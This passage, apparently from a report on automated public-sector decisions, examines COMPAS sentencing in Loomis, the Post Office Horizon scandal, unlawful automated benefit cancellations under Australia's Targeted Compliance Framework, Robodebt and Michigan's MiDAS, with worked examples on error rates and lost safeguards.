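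The flags are still useful for deciding which files to open first, because a flagged claimant is seven times as likely as the average one to be a true case. Whether a flag justifies anything more depends on the consequence. Suppose that acting on a correct flag does 4 points of good, that sending a letter to an innocent family does 1 point of harm, and that stopping its payments does 36. If *r* is the share of flags that are right, acting on them does more good than harm when 4*r* is greater than (1 − *r*) times the harm to an innocent family. Letters are therefore justified when more than 20% of flags are right, but stopping payments requires more than 90%. The office can justify sending letters about the suspicious claims, but not stopping anyone's payments on a flag alone. The points are value judgements, and whoever set the tool's threshold made them, at least implicitly, with the letter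 in mind.

### COMPAS and the sentencing of Eric Loomis

Northpointe, an American company, designed its risk and needs assessment, COMPAS, to help corrections departments decide on placements and plan treatment, but courts later used it in sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court traced this history in its 2016 judgment, *State of Wisconsin, Plaintiff–Respondent, v. Eric L. Loomis, Defendant–Appellant* (FindLaw). At first only probation and parole departments used tools of this kind. Courts adopted them as concern about reoffending grew, with encouragement from national associations of judges and lawyers, so the change was fairly open. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012.

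Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included three COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless called the scores factors in "determining the appropriate sentence". The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

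Loomis appealed, arguing that this use of the score violated his right to due process. In their *Reply Brief* (2015), his lawyers accepted that corrections staff might properly use COMPAS to allocate resources or assess needs, and objected only to its use in sentencing. A defence expert testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

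The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited what judges may do with the score. They may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live under supervision in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must state these limits and give five warnings:

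- Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, so the court cannot learn how the tool weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data and can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Users must keep monitoring such tools and adjusting them as populations change.
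- Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing, but for corrections decisions on treatment, supervision and parole.

The fourth warning is about using the tool in a new place, and the fifth is about using it for a new decision. The court had reason to worry about place, because results varied in other states. A New York study found the reoffending scale's accuracy satisfactory. In California, a 2007 study could not recommend COMPAS for use on individuals. A 2010 California study called the tool reliable but found that only the general reoffending scale, not the violence scale, met the conventional standard.

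The court allows judges to use a low score to divert someone from prison, but a score may not determine whether anyone goes there. These limits are hard to apply because judges who treat a low score as a reason for leniency may also treat the lack of one as a reason for severity. Something like this happened in Virginia, where judges became harsher towards nonviolent offenders who were not recommended for diversion.

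It is also hard to check whether a judge has kept to the limits. The trial judge said later that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. The judge may well have been right, since Loomis had a long record. But the court's finding relies heavily on the judge's account of his reasoning, much as the approvals at Revenue NSW relied on what an official said they had thought.

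One justice who agreed with the result wanted to go beyond warnings and require judges to explain on the record the tool's relevance, strengths, and weaknesses. She also disclosed that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, and that it had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe about it. Trial judges can learn from the five warnings that important information is missing, but the warnings don't provide that information.

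### Horizon, from benefit payments to criminal evidence

The Post Office's Horizon system also moved far from its original purpose. *BA/POCL Automation* (1999), a report to British ministers, dates the project to 1993 and lists a more secure way of paying benefits among its objectives. Claimants would use a magnetic card instead of paper documents to collect their money. The Benefits Agency and Post Office Counters Ltd awarded the contract to Pathway, a subsidiary of the computer company ICL, in 1996. According to the National Audit Office's *The cancellation of the benefits payment card project*, the project was also meant to automate post offices, and delays to the card led to a radical restructuring in May 1999.

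The Post Office kept the computers after the benefit payment card was dropped. Its *Post Implementation Review Board* describes how the primary aim changed from the card to automating every branch once the Benefits Agency had withdrawn. *Briefing from David Sibbick re T&I committee reports on Post Office* presents this as a simplification that would allow the Post Office to automate 40,000 counter positions by 2001. Automation had been an aim of the original contract, so this was an open change of priorities and hardly function creep.

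The Post Office ruined people's lives by changing the consequence of an accounting entry. In ordinary bookkeeping, a shortfall is a reason to look for a mistake. The Post Office treated shortfalls in Horizon as proof that money was missing and that the postmaster, who held the contract to run the branch, was liable for it. Between 2000 and 2013, it also used this data to prosecute postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales for offences such as theft and false accounting. Other authorities brought similar prosecutions in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

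Some of the losses that Horizon showed had never occurred. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, found that employees of the supplier, by then part of Fujitsu, knew before the launch that faults in Horizon could produce illusory losses and gains. Williams was satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some senior, also knew this or should have known it. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they had the system, but the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Many hundreds of people were wrongly convicted, and the Post Office wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses.

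Horizon produced evidence, while people at the Post Office chose to prosecute and courts convicted, so it was not a decision tool in the sense that COMPAS is. But if an investigator or a court treats a Horizon figure as conclusive, that figure settles the main fact in the case. Treating it as conclusive is unjustified even if the system is nearly always right. Suppose, with invented figures, that in one year theft causes a shortfall in 10 of 19,000 branches and software faults cause a false one in 20. Horizon would show no false shortfall in 99.9% of branches, but two-thirds of the shortfalls it did show would be false.

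The system's reuse explains only part of the scandal. Honest answers to the early complaints could have stopped most of the harm, whatever the system's original purpose. The inquiry has not yet published its detailed account of who knew what. In July, Sir Wyn Williams wrote that the remaining five volumes were some months from completion and would appear together (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026). By 30 September 2026, the Horizon redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

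### General-purpose language models

To move COMPAS into the courtroom, somebody had to arrange for the scores to reach the judge. A general-purpose language model, which its developer trains on a vast range of text rather than for one job, removes most of this work. A member of staff can give it a new task by typing an instruction in ordinary words.

Reusing a language model for a new task can also remove an opportunity to check for errors. To build a conventional classifier for a new task, an agency needs past cases with known outcomes, and it can set some of them aside to measure the classifier's errors. A language model can produce answers without any such cases, so an office can start using them without ever learning how often they are right. A classifier for loan defaults also requires particular fields and can't do much with a letter from a school, while a language model accepts almost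 any text and usually returns a fluent answer, whether or not it is good at the task.

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office licenses a language model to summarise claimants' letters. A busy caseworker adds a line to the prompt asking whether the family seems to have moved abroad. Colleagues copy the line because it saves time, and after a few months a supervisor starts sending the flagged families to the fraud team. The office now has a fraud detection tool, without having bought new software or changed any code. The caseworker designed it, probably without realising, and nobody knows its detection rate or how many innocent families it flags. This case fits Koops's definition better than COMPAS or Horizon does, because nobody had to announce a change at any point.

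### When reuse is worth it

There are good reasons to reuse tools. Building a separate one for every decision would be expensive and would leave agencies with even more programs that nobody understands. Users have found many of the faults in code that has run for years, which helps as long as the owner listens to them. Two offices with the same tool are also more likely to treat similar people alike. Deciding without a tool may be worse. The Wisconsin court noted that decisions about treatment and supervision had often depended on a judge's intuition or a corrections officer's standard practice.

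Reuse can also expose harm. The health algorithm did not use race, but Obermeyer and colleagues revealed its bias by comparing the scores of patients who identified as Black with those of white patients. Kornweitz considers this a deliberate and valuable use of function creep.

The law already restricts some reuse. Under the GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation*, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not process it further in a way incompatible with them. Kornweitz objects that it is often unclear what counts as incompatible, and that police and intelligence agencies can override the principle in the name of national security. He also discusses a proposal by Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou to build the limits into police software. The software would pause when a new use might be incompatible and wait for a person to clear it. A pause can hurt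 people, for example if they need the system to issue their documents. It also can't control what happens to an output after it leaves the system, such as a judge reading a COMPAS bar chart in a sentencing report.

A check is therefore more reliable at the point where the agency decides to rely on the output. Before a new use begins, someone with the authority to refuse it should identify the decision, the people affected and the consequence of a flag, and compare them with the designers' recorded intentions. If any of these has changed, the agency should test the tool as if it were new and set a new threshold. If the consequence is serious, the agency should also require evidence that doesn't come from the tool, and let the affected person see and dispute the data. The Wisconsin court required independent reasons for a sentence, whereas the Post Office insisted that Horizon's data was wholly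 reliable while postmasters were telling it otherwise.

Testing the tool on the new population takes many investigations, mostly to find the cases it misses. In the invented benefits office, staff could investigate 200 of the 1,140 flagged claimants at random. They would find about 28 true cases, enough to show that between 9% and 19% of the flags are right. Missed cases are much harder to find, because there are only 40 among the 8,860 people without a flag. A random check of 200 of them would find one on average, and to find ten the office would have to investigate about 2,200. An office that can't investigate that many people can still use the tool to choose which files to open first, provided that staff then decide each case on other evidence.

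## When the law changes and the software does not

An agency can keep using the same unchanged tool on the same people for the same purpose and still lose the legal basis for its decisions when Parliament changes the law. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who miss obligations such as appointments and job searches. In April 2022 Parliament replaced "must" with "may" in the section on cancelling their payments, so officials now had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate. The software kept cancelling payments automatically for more than two years.

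### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

The framework started in July 2018. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and another agency, Services Australia, pays the benefits and imposes the penalties. Private contractors called providers set most job seekers' tasks. A provider that decides someone missed a task without a valid reason can record a demerit. After three demerits, the provider checks whether the person is capable of doing the tasks, and after five in six months, Services Australia checks too. Anyone it considers capable enters the Penalty Zone. A first failure there without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment, a second costs two weeks' payment, and a third ends the payment. The person then has to reapply and goes four weeks without payment.

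The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, produced two reports on the Targeted Compliance Framework. The first, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), describes how the scheme handled a job seeker's third failure before April 2022. An official at Services Australia judged only whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If not, the official recorded the failure and the system cancelled the payment. This matched section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, which said the Secretary, who heads the department, "must" impose the penalty once the conditions were met.

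The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), covers 18,170 failures that providers reported against people in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024. Services Australia rejected 27% of them after talking to the job seeker, often because the person had been ill or had confused the date or place. Officials therefore made a real decision in each case, but only about whether to accept the person's excuse.

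### "May" instead of "must"

From 8 April 2022, the Secretary "may" cancel the payment. In the explanatory memorandum, the government said this allowed officials to spare someone if the penalty would have no practical effect or was "otherwise not the appropriate response". One example was a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. An official who found no reasonable excuse now had to consider whether cancellation was the right response.

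Nobody changed the software, so it still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded the failure. This left officials no point at which to consider the person's circumstances, and they did not consider them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful. In administrative law terms, the old rule now fettered a discretion that staff did not know they had. Drift usually happens when practice moves away from a fixed delegation, but here the law changed while practice stayed the same.

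By 4 July 2024 there had been 985 such cancellations, affecting 964 people. Some reports give 9,642 people, a misreading of "964" followed by footnote mark 2. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but, on average, 16% of the people using providers' services.

Section 6A of the same Act did not protect the cancellations. It lets the Secretary arrange for computer programs to make decisions and deems those decisions to be the Secretary's own, which the Fines Act in New South Wales does not do. But section 6A only settles whose decision it is. Neither the program nor any official had taken the required step of weighing the job seeker's circumstances, and treating the output as the Secretary's decision could not make up for that.

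It is less clear whether a program that did weigh circumstances could lawfully exercise a discretion. In guidance quoted in the first report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that the courts have not settled whether every discretion must be exercised by a person, and advises agencies not to automate one without independent legal advice.

### How two teams missed the same change

DEWR had itself asked for the amendment. It told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the intent was "to better reflect existing practice and procedures", so it had not planned to change either. Staff did sometimes accept an excuse shortly after a cancellation and reinstate the payment at once, and the amendment was partly meant to support that practice. But the word "may" gave officials a much wider choice than that.

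When DEWR's policy team instructed the department's lawyers, it wrongly assumed they knew that the system cancelled payments automatically. The lawyers wrongly assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant. The lawyers later said that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions", but they had not considered how the wording would affect the automated cancellations.

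Services Australia nearly caught the problem in April 2021. After seeing a draft of the bill, it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". It met with DEWR on 27 April. DEWR wrote afterwards that the bill was meant to support existing processes and that, as it understood the discussion, Services Australia had found no effects on its work. The Commonwealth Ombudsman saw no record of how Services Australia reached that view, and no sign that it raised the matter again. The agencies were working quickly on a large bill, which went to Parliament a month later.

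The Australian amendment opened a gap between law and practice, although DEWR had expected the two to match afterwards, as they had in the Netherlands after the student finance reform of 1986. DEWR's later compensation review gives a rough idea of the gap's size. The department decided to compensate only people whose payments would have continued if an official had exercised the discretion lawfully, and by December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964. By its own assessment, the discretion would have changed the result for about two-thirds of them. The reviewers were reconstructing decisions up to three years old and knew that something had gone wrong, so they may have been more lenient than an official at the time. But they also turned people down for lack of information, which would make the estimate too low.

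### Why quality assurance found nothing

Both agencies ran checks. DEWR reviewed demerits and the histories of people entering the Penalty Zone, and tested the software before each release to see whether it followed the business rules. Services Australia had a quality checking system to find decisions that the legislation did not support. But its staff believed that the automated cancellations complied with the law, so the Commonwealth Ombudsman thought these checks were unlikely to have caught them.

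The software tests had the same weakness as the green lights at Revenue NSW. They checked the system against its own rules, which it followed correctly. To notice the missing step, someone would have had to start from the new statute and check the code against it.

The Ombudsman's guidance recommends regular monitoring, as well as testing from the legislation upwards whenever an agency modifies a system. Here nobody modified the system, so an agency that tested only after software changes would have had no reason to test this one. A change in the law should therefore prompt a test even if the code stays the same.

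A count of cases in which officials found no reasonable excuse but still decided against cancellation might also have revealed the problem. There should have been some such cases after April 2022. If the count stays at zero for months, either every case deserves the full penalty or nobody is using the discretion.

### Ten months from warning to pause

Outside lawyers eventually spotted the problem while advising DEWR on something else.

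| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | The lawyers warn DEWR that the cancellations may be unlawful |
| About six weeks later | DEWR formally asks for advice |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft advice |
| 4 July 2024 | The Secretary pauses cancellations under section 42AF(2), without a public announcement |
| September 2024 | The lawyers finalise the advice |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR staff brief the Ombudsman's office |
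| 26 February 2025 | The Secretary tells a Senate committee about the 964 people |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman did not decide whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk. By March 2024 DEWR had enough information to act, and he concluded that by waiting until July it had passed the risk to job seekers. If the cancellations came at a steady rate, about 350 of the 985 happened after the first warning and more than 100 after the draft advice.

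The software did not always stop when the Secretary ordered a pause, either. On 24 September 2024 the Secretary paused a different type of cancellation, under section 42AM, for people who fail to reconnect with employment services within four weeks of a notice. The system then cancelled the payments of another 45 people between October and December. The Secretary had the legal power to stop these cancellations, but the department could not stop the software from making them. The second report also mentions concerns about other cancellations under section 42AM and cites a *Guardian* analysis that estimated that illegal cancellations had affected more than 300,000 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman did not investigate that figure.

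### The fault found in 2020

DEWR knew before the amendment that the software could penalise people wrongly. In April 2020 its IT staff found an error, present since 2018, that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. A second error with the same effect followed a policy change in December 2020. The two errors affected 1,165 people, but the department's assurance staff did not uncover the wrongful penalties until July 2023. The repairs then caused a third error, which led to 99 wrongful penalties for 73 people. A fourth error, also present since 2018, put 88 people into the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing whether they were capable of their tasks.

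These were mistakes in carrying out the rules, and fixing them does not correct outdated rules like those behind the cancellations under section 42AF(2). Still, the Commonwealth Ombudsman thought the 2020 fault should have made DEWR more careful when it amended the law behind the same system.

### The safeguards Parliament ordered

The 2022 Act also required the Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a legal instrument covering natural justice, human rights, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services. DEWR drafted the instrument and consulted on it during 2022 and 2023. The draft would have required reasonable steps to assure the quality of automated processes. DEWR deferred the instrument after the royal commission on Robodebt, to keep it consistent with a government-wide approach to automated decisions that the Attorney-General's Department was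 developing.

More than three years after the Act there was still no framework, and job seekers faced automated penalties throughout the delay. DEWR's reason was understandable, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman pointed out that the Secretary could have made the framework and revised it later if it conflicted with the wider reform of the law on automated decisions across government. The Attorney-General's Department had published a consultation paper on that reform by August 2025.

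### What Deloitte found in the system

In December 2024 DEWR commissioned a review from the consulting firm Deloitte. In September 2025 Deloitte replaced the July version of its report, *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), to correct errors in the citations, the reference list and the summary of the Amato court case. It said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations.

Deloitte rated the system "not effective" on all three points it assessed: delivering the scheme in line with law and policy, IT performance, and governance. DEWR's documents listed over 370 business rules without consistently connecting them to the law, and mixed rules about job seekers with rules that only kept the software running. Programmers had made emergency fixes directly in the code, often without reference to the original design. Staff had to work backwards from the system's behaviour to explain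 what had happened in a person's case. The reviewers received no records of human decision-making where the law required the Secretary or a delegate to exercise discretion.

Despite this, Deloitte argued against suspending the whole scheme, citing a detected error rate of less than 0.01%. This figure is misleading. The four IT errors affected 1,326 people in a system handling more than 640,000 cases, which would be about 0.2%. The rate falls below 0.01% only if the same job seekers are counted again every month, and most of them were never close to losing a payment. The calculation also leaves out the 964 people whose payments the system cancelled unlawfully. For cancellations under section 42AF(2), the error rate was 100%, because nobody exercised the discretion in any of the 985 decisions.

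### Repairing the harm

By 1 December 2025 DEWR had recommended compensation of A$936,124.80 for the 651 people, or about A$1,440 each, which is close to four weeks of the basic unemployment payment. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the process unfair. If DEWR's records did not show a loss, it asked the job seeker for more information about events up to three years earlier. It sent this request to 361 people, and 54 replied. Its first letter did not include the date of the cancellation. Anyone with further losses, such as late payment fees, had to make a separate claim, and no one had done so.

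In February 2025, seven months after the Secretary had paused the cancellations, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their next failure could end their payment.

The second report also covers the earlier decisions that had brought people to the point of cancellation. In three months of 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 job seekers and found that 51% could not meet the requirements their providers had set. In about 60% of those cases, the main reason was information the person had only just disclosed. Officials often had little information on file, so the result depended heavily on how well job seekers could explain their situation to a stranger.

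### The recommendations and the failures behind them

The two Ombudsman reports made 15 recommendations.

| Report | Recommendation | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1 | Keep the pause until cancellations under section 42AF(2) comply with the law | Software that left no room for discretion |
| First, 2 | Make the Digital Protections Framework | Over three years without a required safeguard |
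| First, 3 | Give staff a guide to who does what in drafting laws, including who checks automated systems | Policy and legal teams relying on each other |
| First, 4 | Train staff every year in administrative law and discretion | Staff unaware that they had a choice |
| First, 5 | Check continuously that the scheme complies with the law | Tests against outdated rules |
| First, 6 | Plan how to find, measure and repair errors, including at scale | Slow repair, one case at a time |
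| First, 7 | Fix harmful automation errors quickly and tell the Ombudsman | Ten months before the pause and nearly five more before the briefing |
| Second, 1 | Keep public information current, count all losses and help people to claim | Misleading letters and unfair compensation |
| Second, 2 | Improve providers' records | Officials deciding from thin files |
| Second, 3 | Explain penalties and appeal rights in writing | Letters without proper reasons |
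| Second, 4 | Clarify how to complain or seek a review | Confusing public information |
| Second, 5 | Use data on overturned decisions to correct providers | Frequent provider mistakes |
| Second, 6 | Ideally allow five days before suspending payments in the Penalty Zone | Immediate automatic suspension |
| Second, 7 | Publish reasons for provider ratings and mark missing data "not assessed" | "Moderate" ratings without evidence |
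| Second, 8 | Use complaint, risk and overturn data in overseeing providers | Little action against poor providers |

Recommendation 5 of the first report comes closest to addressing the original cause. Training alone would not have solved the problem, because even if an official had understood the new discretion, the system would still have cancelled the payment when it recorded the failure. The guide to drafting roles should help if it makes a named person responsible for comparing each amendment with the software.

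Deloitte's recommendations overlap with these but cover the system itself in more detail. Deloitte recommended a register linking each rule to the law and regular reviews of the software against current legislation. It also wanted policy, legal and IT staff to design changes together, so that no team has to guess what another knows. To prevent a repeat of the 45 cancellations, it called for controls, within three months, to ensure that a legal decision to stop takes effect in the system.

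Both agencies accepted the recommendations in the first report that applied to them. In its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR promised no reductions or cancellations until it could clearly show that the process complied with the law. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted the second report's recommendations "as they pertain to the department". Services Australia did not accept that report's recommendation on automatic suspensions, which it considered a policy matter for DEWR.

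### The position in late 2026

DEWR restarted part of the scheme on 26 October 2026, according to its progress page. It resumed cancellations for people who do not reconnect within four weeks and suspensions for refusing work. It had begun inviting people in batches to claim compensation, and now accepts claims for non-financial loss. Four and a half years after Parliament required it, the Digital Protections Framework was still a draft, following a public consultation in September. The Australian Greens' *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026) criticised the decision to resume penalties.

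Cancellations under section 42AF(2) are still on hold. In August, the department's new Secretary, Simon Duggan, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that they would resume only with the necessary safeguards, probably in the first quarter of 2027. The government has committed to involving humans in key decisions and to using discretion properly where the law requires it. The Point (2026) reports that most of a A$44 million budget measure will go towards human decision-makers.

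These officials should have enough time to consider each case. The 985 cancellations were spread over 27 months, fewer than two per working day nationwide, whereas an official at Revenue NSW approved orders against thousands of debtors in one batch. Services Australia was already talking to job seekers about their excuses, so the same official could also consider whether losing four weeks' income was a fair response. To judge that well, the official needs to know about the person's health, housing and past dealings with the provider, which the provider may not have recorded.

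## How checks on a system are removed or stop working

The quality checks on Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework stayed in place but failed because staff tested the software against outdated rules. A check can also lapse because staff are busy and nothing seems to go wrong without it, or a manager can remove it after deciding it costs too much. The cause matters because knowingly removing a check isn't drift.

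Safety researchers have mostly studied lost checks in ships, aircraft and spacecraft, where losing a check can lead to a wreck. A benefits office that loses a check can make wrong decisions for years without any event as visible as a wreck.

### Migration, practical drift and the normalisation of deviance

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, drew on decades of research into industrial risk at a Danish laboratory. He described three limits on how a workplace can operate: the organisation can run out of money, its staff can have more work than they will accept, or its operations can become unsafe. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, and both tend to move everyday practice towards the limit of safe operation. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, people in separate departments had each tried to save money or time without seeing how much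 of the safety margin the others had used.

Backup checks can hide this drift, because losing one may have little visible effect at first. Suppose an office makes 1,000 wrong draft decisions a year and has three independent checks that each catch 80% of the errors reaching them (invented figures). Eight wrong decisions get past all three checks. If one check lapses, the number rises to 40, which the office may not notice. If a second lapses, it rises to 200.

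The accidental shooting down of two American Black Hawk helicopters killed 26 peacekeepers, according to Leemann (2011), in *Practical drift and writing safety rules*. In a book published in 2000, Snook, a US Army officer, attributes the incident partly to *practical drift*, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each unit adapts general rules to its own work. This can go well until one unit has to rely on another to follow the written procedure.

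Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that NASA had a clear decision-making structure and consistently followed it before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although the sociologist Diane Vaughan had expected to find rule-breaking. Engineers knew about the problem with the rubber seals in the booster rockets. They could examine the seals only after a flight, and the shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers advised against flying below 53°F, but their managers overruled them and the shuttle took off at 36°F. Vaughan called this pattern the *normalisation of deviance* in her 1996 book. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she describes how behaviour that outsiders see as deviant can become normal to the people inside an organisation.

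An office that decides cases could lose a check in any of these ways. For example, a benefits office might require an officer to phone the employer before claiming that someone was overpaid. In Rasmussen's account, managers raise the weekly target, officers start to skip calls that seem unnecessary, and each skipped call looks sensible. In Snook's, one branch stops calling large employers because their payroll records are usually right, but still marks the files "verified", so the debt collection team in another city assumes that someone called.

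In Vaughan's version, officers make every call. When appeals show that 5% of the debts are wrong, managers investigate, fix something and accept that rate. When the rate reaches 8% the next year, they compare it with the 5% they have already accepted, and after a few years they accept 20%. An audit that compares the files with the written procedure would catch the branch that skips calls, but it would find nothing wrong here. To catch this problem, the auditor would have to compare the current error rate with the standard the office set at the start.

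None of these ideas fits a manager who knowingly abolishes the phone call.

### The checks that Robodebt removed

Robodebt was the Australian government's scheme for recovering welfare overpayments by comparing what people had told the Department of Human Services (DHS) with what employers had told the tax office. Catherine Holmes led a royal commission into the scheme, which is a public inquiry with strong powers. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the preface and overview of her findings.

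DHS had compared these records for years, but only to select files for an officer to review. Each year it picked about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the person to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to provide more specific payment details. DHS raised debts only after these steps.

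Under Robodebt, DHS could raise a debt from the tax figure alone, without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. If the recipient didn't explain the discrepancy online, the system spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often a whole year. DHS had averaged income this way before, but only in limited circumstances and often when the recipient agreed the result was accurate.

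Averaging income can create a false debt even when a person reports honestly. In a simplified example with invented rules, a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The software divides her A$13,000 by 26 and treats the resulting A$500 as her income in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all. A 10% penalty brings the debt to A$2,860, although she owes nothing. Her payslips would have shown this, but nobody was required to ask her employer for them any more.

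DHS used to have to establish that a debt existed, using legal powers to get information from employers. Now recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. DHS staff also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online.

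The savings depended on removing the officers. DHS proposed 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, compared with the roughly 60,000 it would have done under the old system. It expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per review. The earlier reviews had probably recovered most of the money, because officers had chosen the files with the largest discrepancies.

*Data matching*, from an Australian Senate committee, dates the end of required manual verification to November 2016. But the royal commission describes a pilot and a manual programme in 2015 in which staff still handled the cases, with DHS relying on the tax data if nobody replied. The safeguard had therefore begun to disappear before the online system arrived, even though staff were still involved, because they no longer had to find out whether the debt was real.

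### Why legal advice did not stop Robodebt

In late 2014, the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its own lawyers about averaging people's income. They pointed out that the law required DHS to consider what a person actually earned in each fortnight, and that averaging might not comply. Separate policy advice warned that debts calculated by averaging could be wrong.

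In February 2015, DHS officials told the responsible ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law. The Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, agreed that the departments should develop it and work on the necessary change. By 3 March the budget proposal no longer mentioned legal risks and said no legislation was required. It left out averaging and said, falsely, that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The royal commission considered it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the legal change was no longer needed.

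The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose findings are narrower. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers while they were preparing the proposal. It found that Serena Wilson also engaged in corrupt conduct, by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison. These findings are on the balance of probabilities, and the investigators concluded that the admissible evidence was too weak to prove criminal offences by either Withnell or Wilson.

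The decision to drop the old checks was therefore deliberate, and some officials knew about the legal problem from the start, so this was not drift. Not everyone who later worked on Robodebt knew what those officials knew, and the cabinet committee approved a proposal that hid the main problem. That ignorance resulted from a false document rather than gradual forgetting.

### Why outside checks did not stop it either

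By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting public criticism, including suggestions that averaging was unlawful. DHS paused it in January 2017 to make improvements. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, officials in the Ombudsman's office proposed an investigation that month. The government's Digital Transformation Agency reviewed the online system in four days instead of the four weeks it had expected, and warned that its work should not be presented as an endorsement.

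The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, from April 2017, examined how the new system had taken over work that compliance officers used to do. The investigation ended up protecting the scheme. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Ombudsman determined that the system was operating consistently with the law and government policy, and the system then resumed. The Ombudsman had received the 2014 legal advice, but with an explanation suggesting that the advice concerned a different proposal. The royal commission found that explanation to be false. Averaging continued until after the federal Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it did not comply with the law.

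People could also challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn a department's decision. Some of its members ruled against averaging. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, quotes the royal commission's finding that DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". Neither department appealed to the tribunal's upper level, where the cases would have become public, so a person who won might escape their own debt while DHS went on averaging other people's income.

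The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran DHS's internal reviews told the royal commission she had never read a key 2017 tribunal ruling that robodebt debts could not be legally enforced. She could hardly judge whether to appeal a ruling she hadn't read. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a Federal Court judge who thought the government could have avoided much of the distress by heeding the tribunal's rulings or appealing them so that a court could settle the question.

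The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes recommendations that address several of these failures. It recommends that the departments identify significant tribunal rulings and bring them to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions. If the departments don't finalise draft legal advice within three months, they should document why. Officials would also have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman with investigations. Passing on rulings more reliably would help officials who don't know about a problem, but would do much less to stop those who already know and want the scheme to continue.

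### How MiDAS turned silence into fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency also removed its checks from the process when it designed MiDAS, a $47 million system that replaced a 30-year-old mainframe. The state was short of money and wanted to process claims more cheaply and catch more fraud. *More than a digital system* (Giest and Klievink, 2022) describes how MiDAS worked.

MiDAS sent people it flagged for suspected fraud an online questionnaire with answers already filled in, some of which automatically led to a finding of fraud. The system also found fraud if the person didn't reply within 10 days, or if it classed the reply as unsatisfactory. The state could then seize tax refunds, take money from wages and add penalties. Fines cost claimants $56.9 million. The system repeatedly rejected claimants' appeals.

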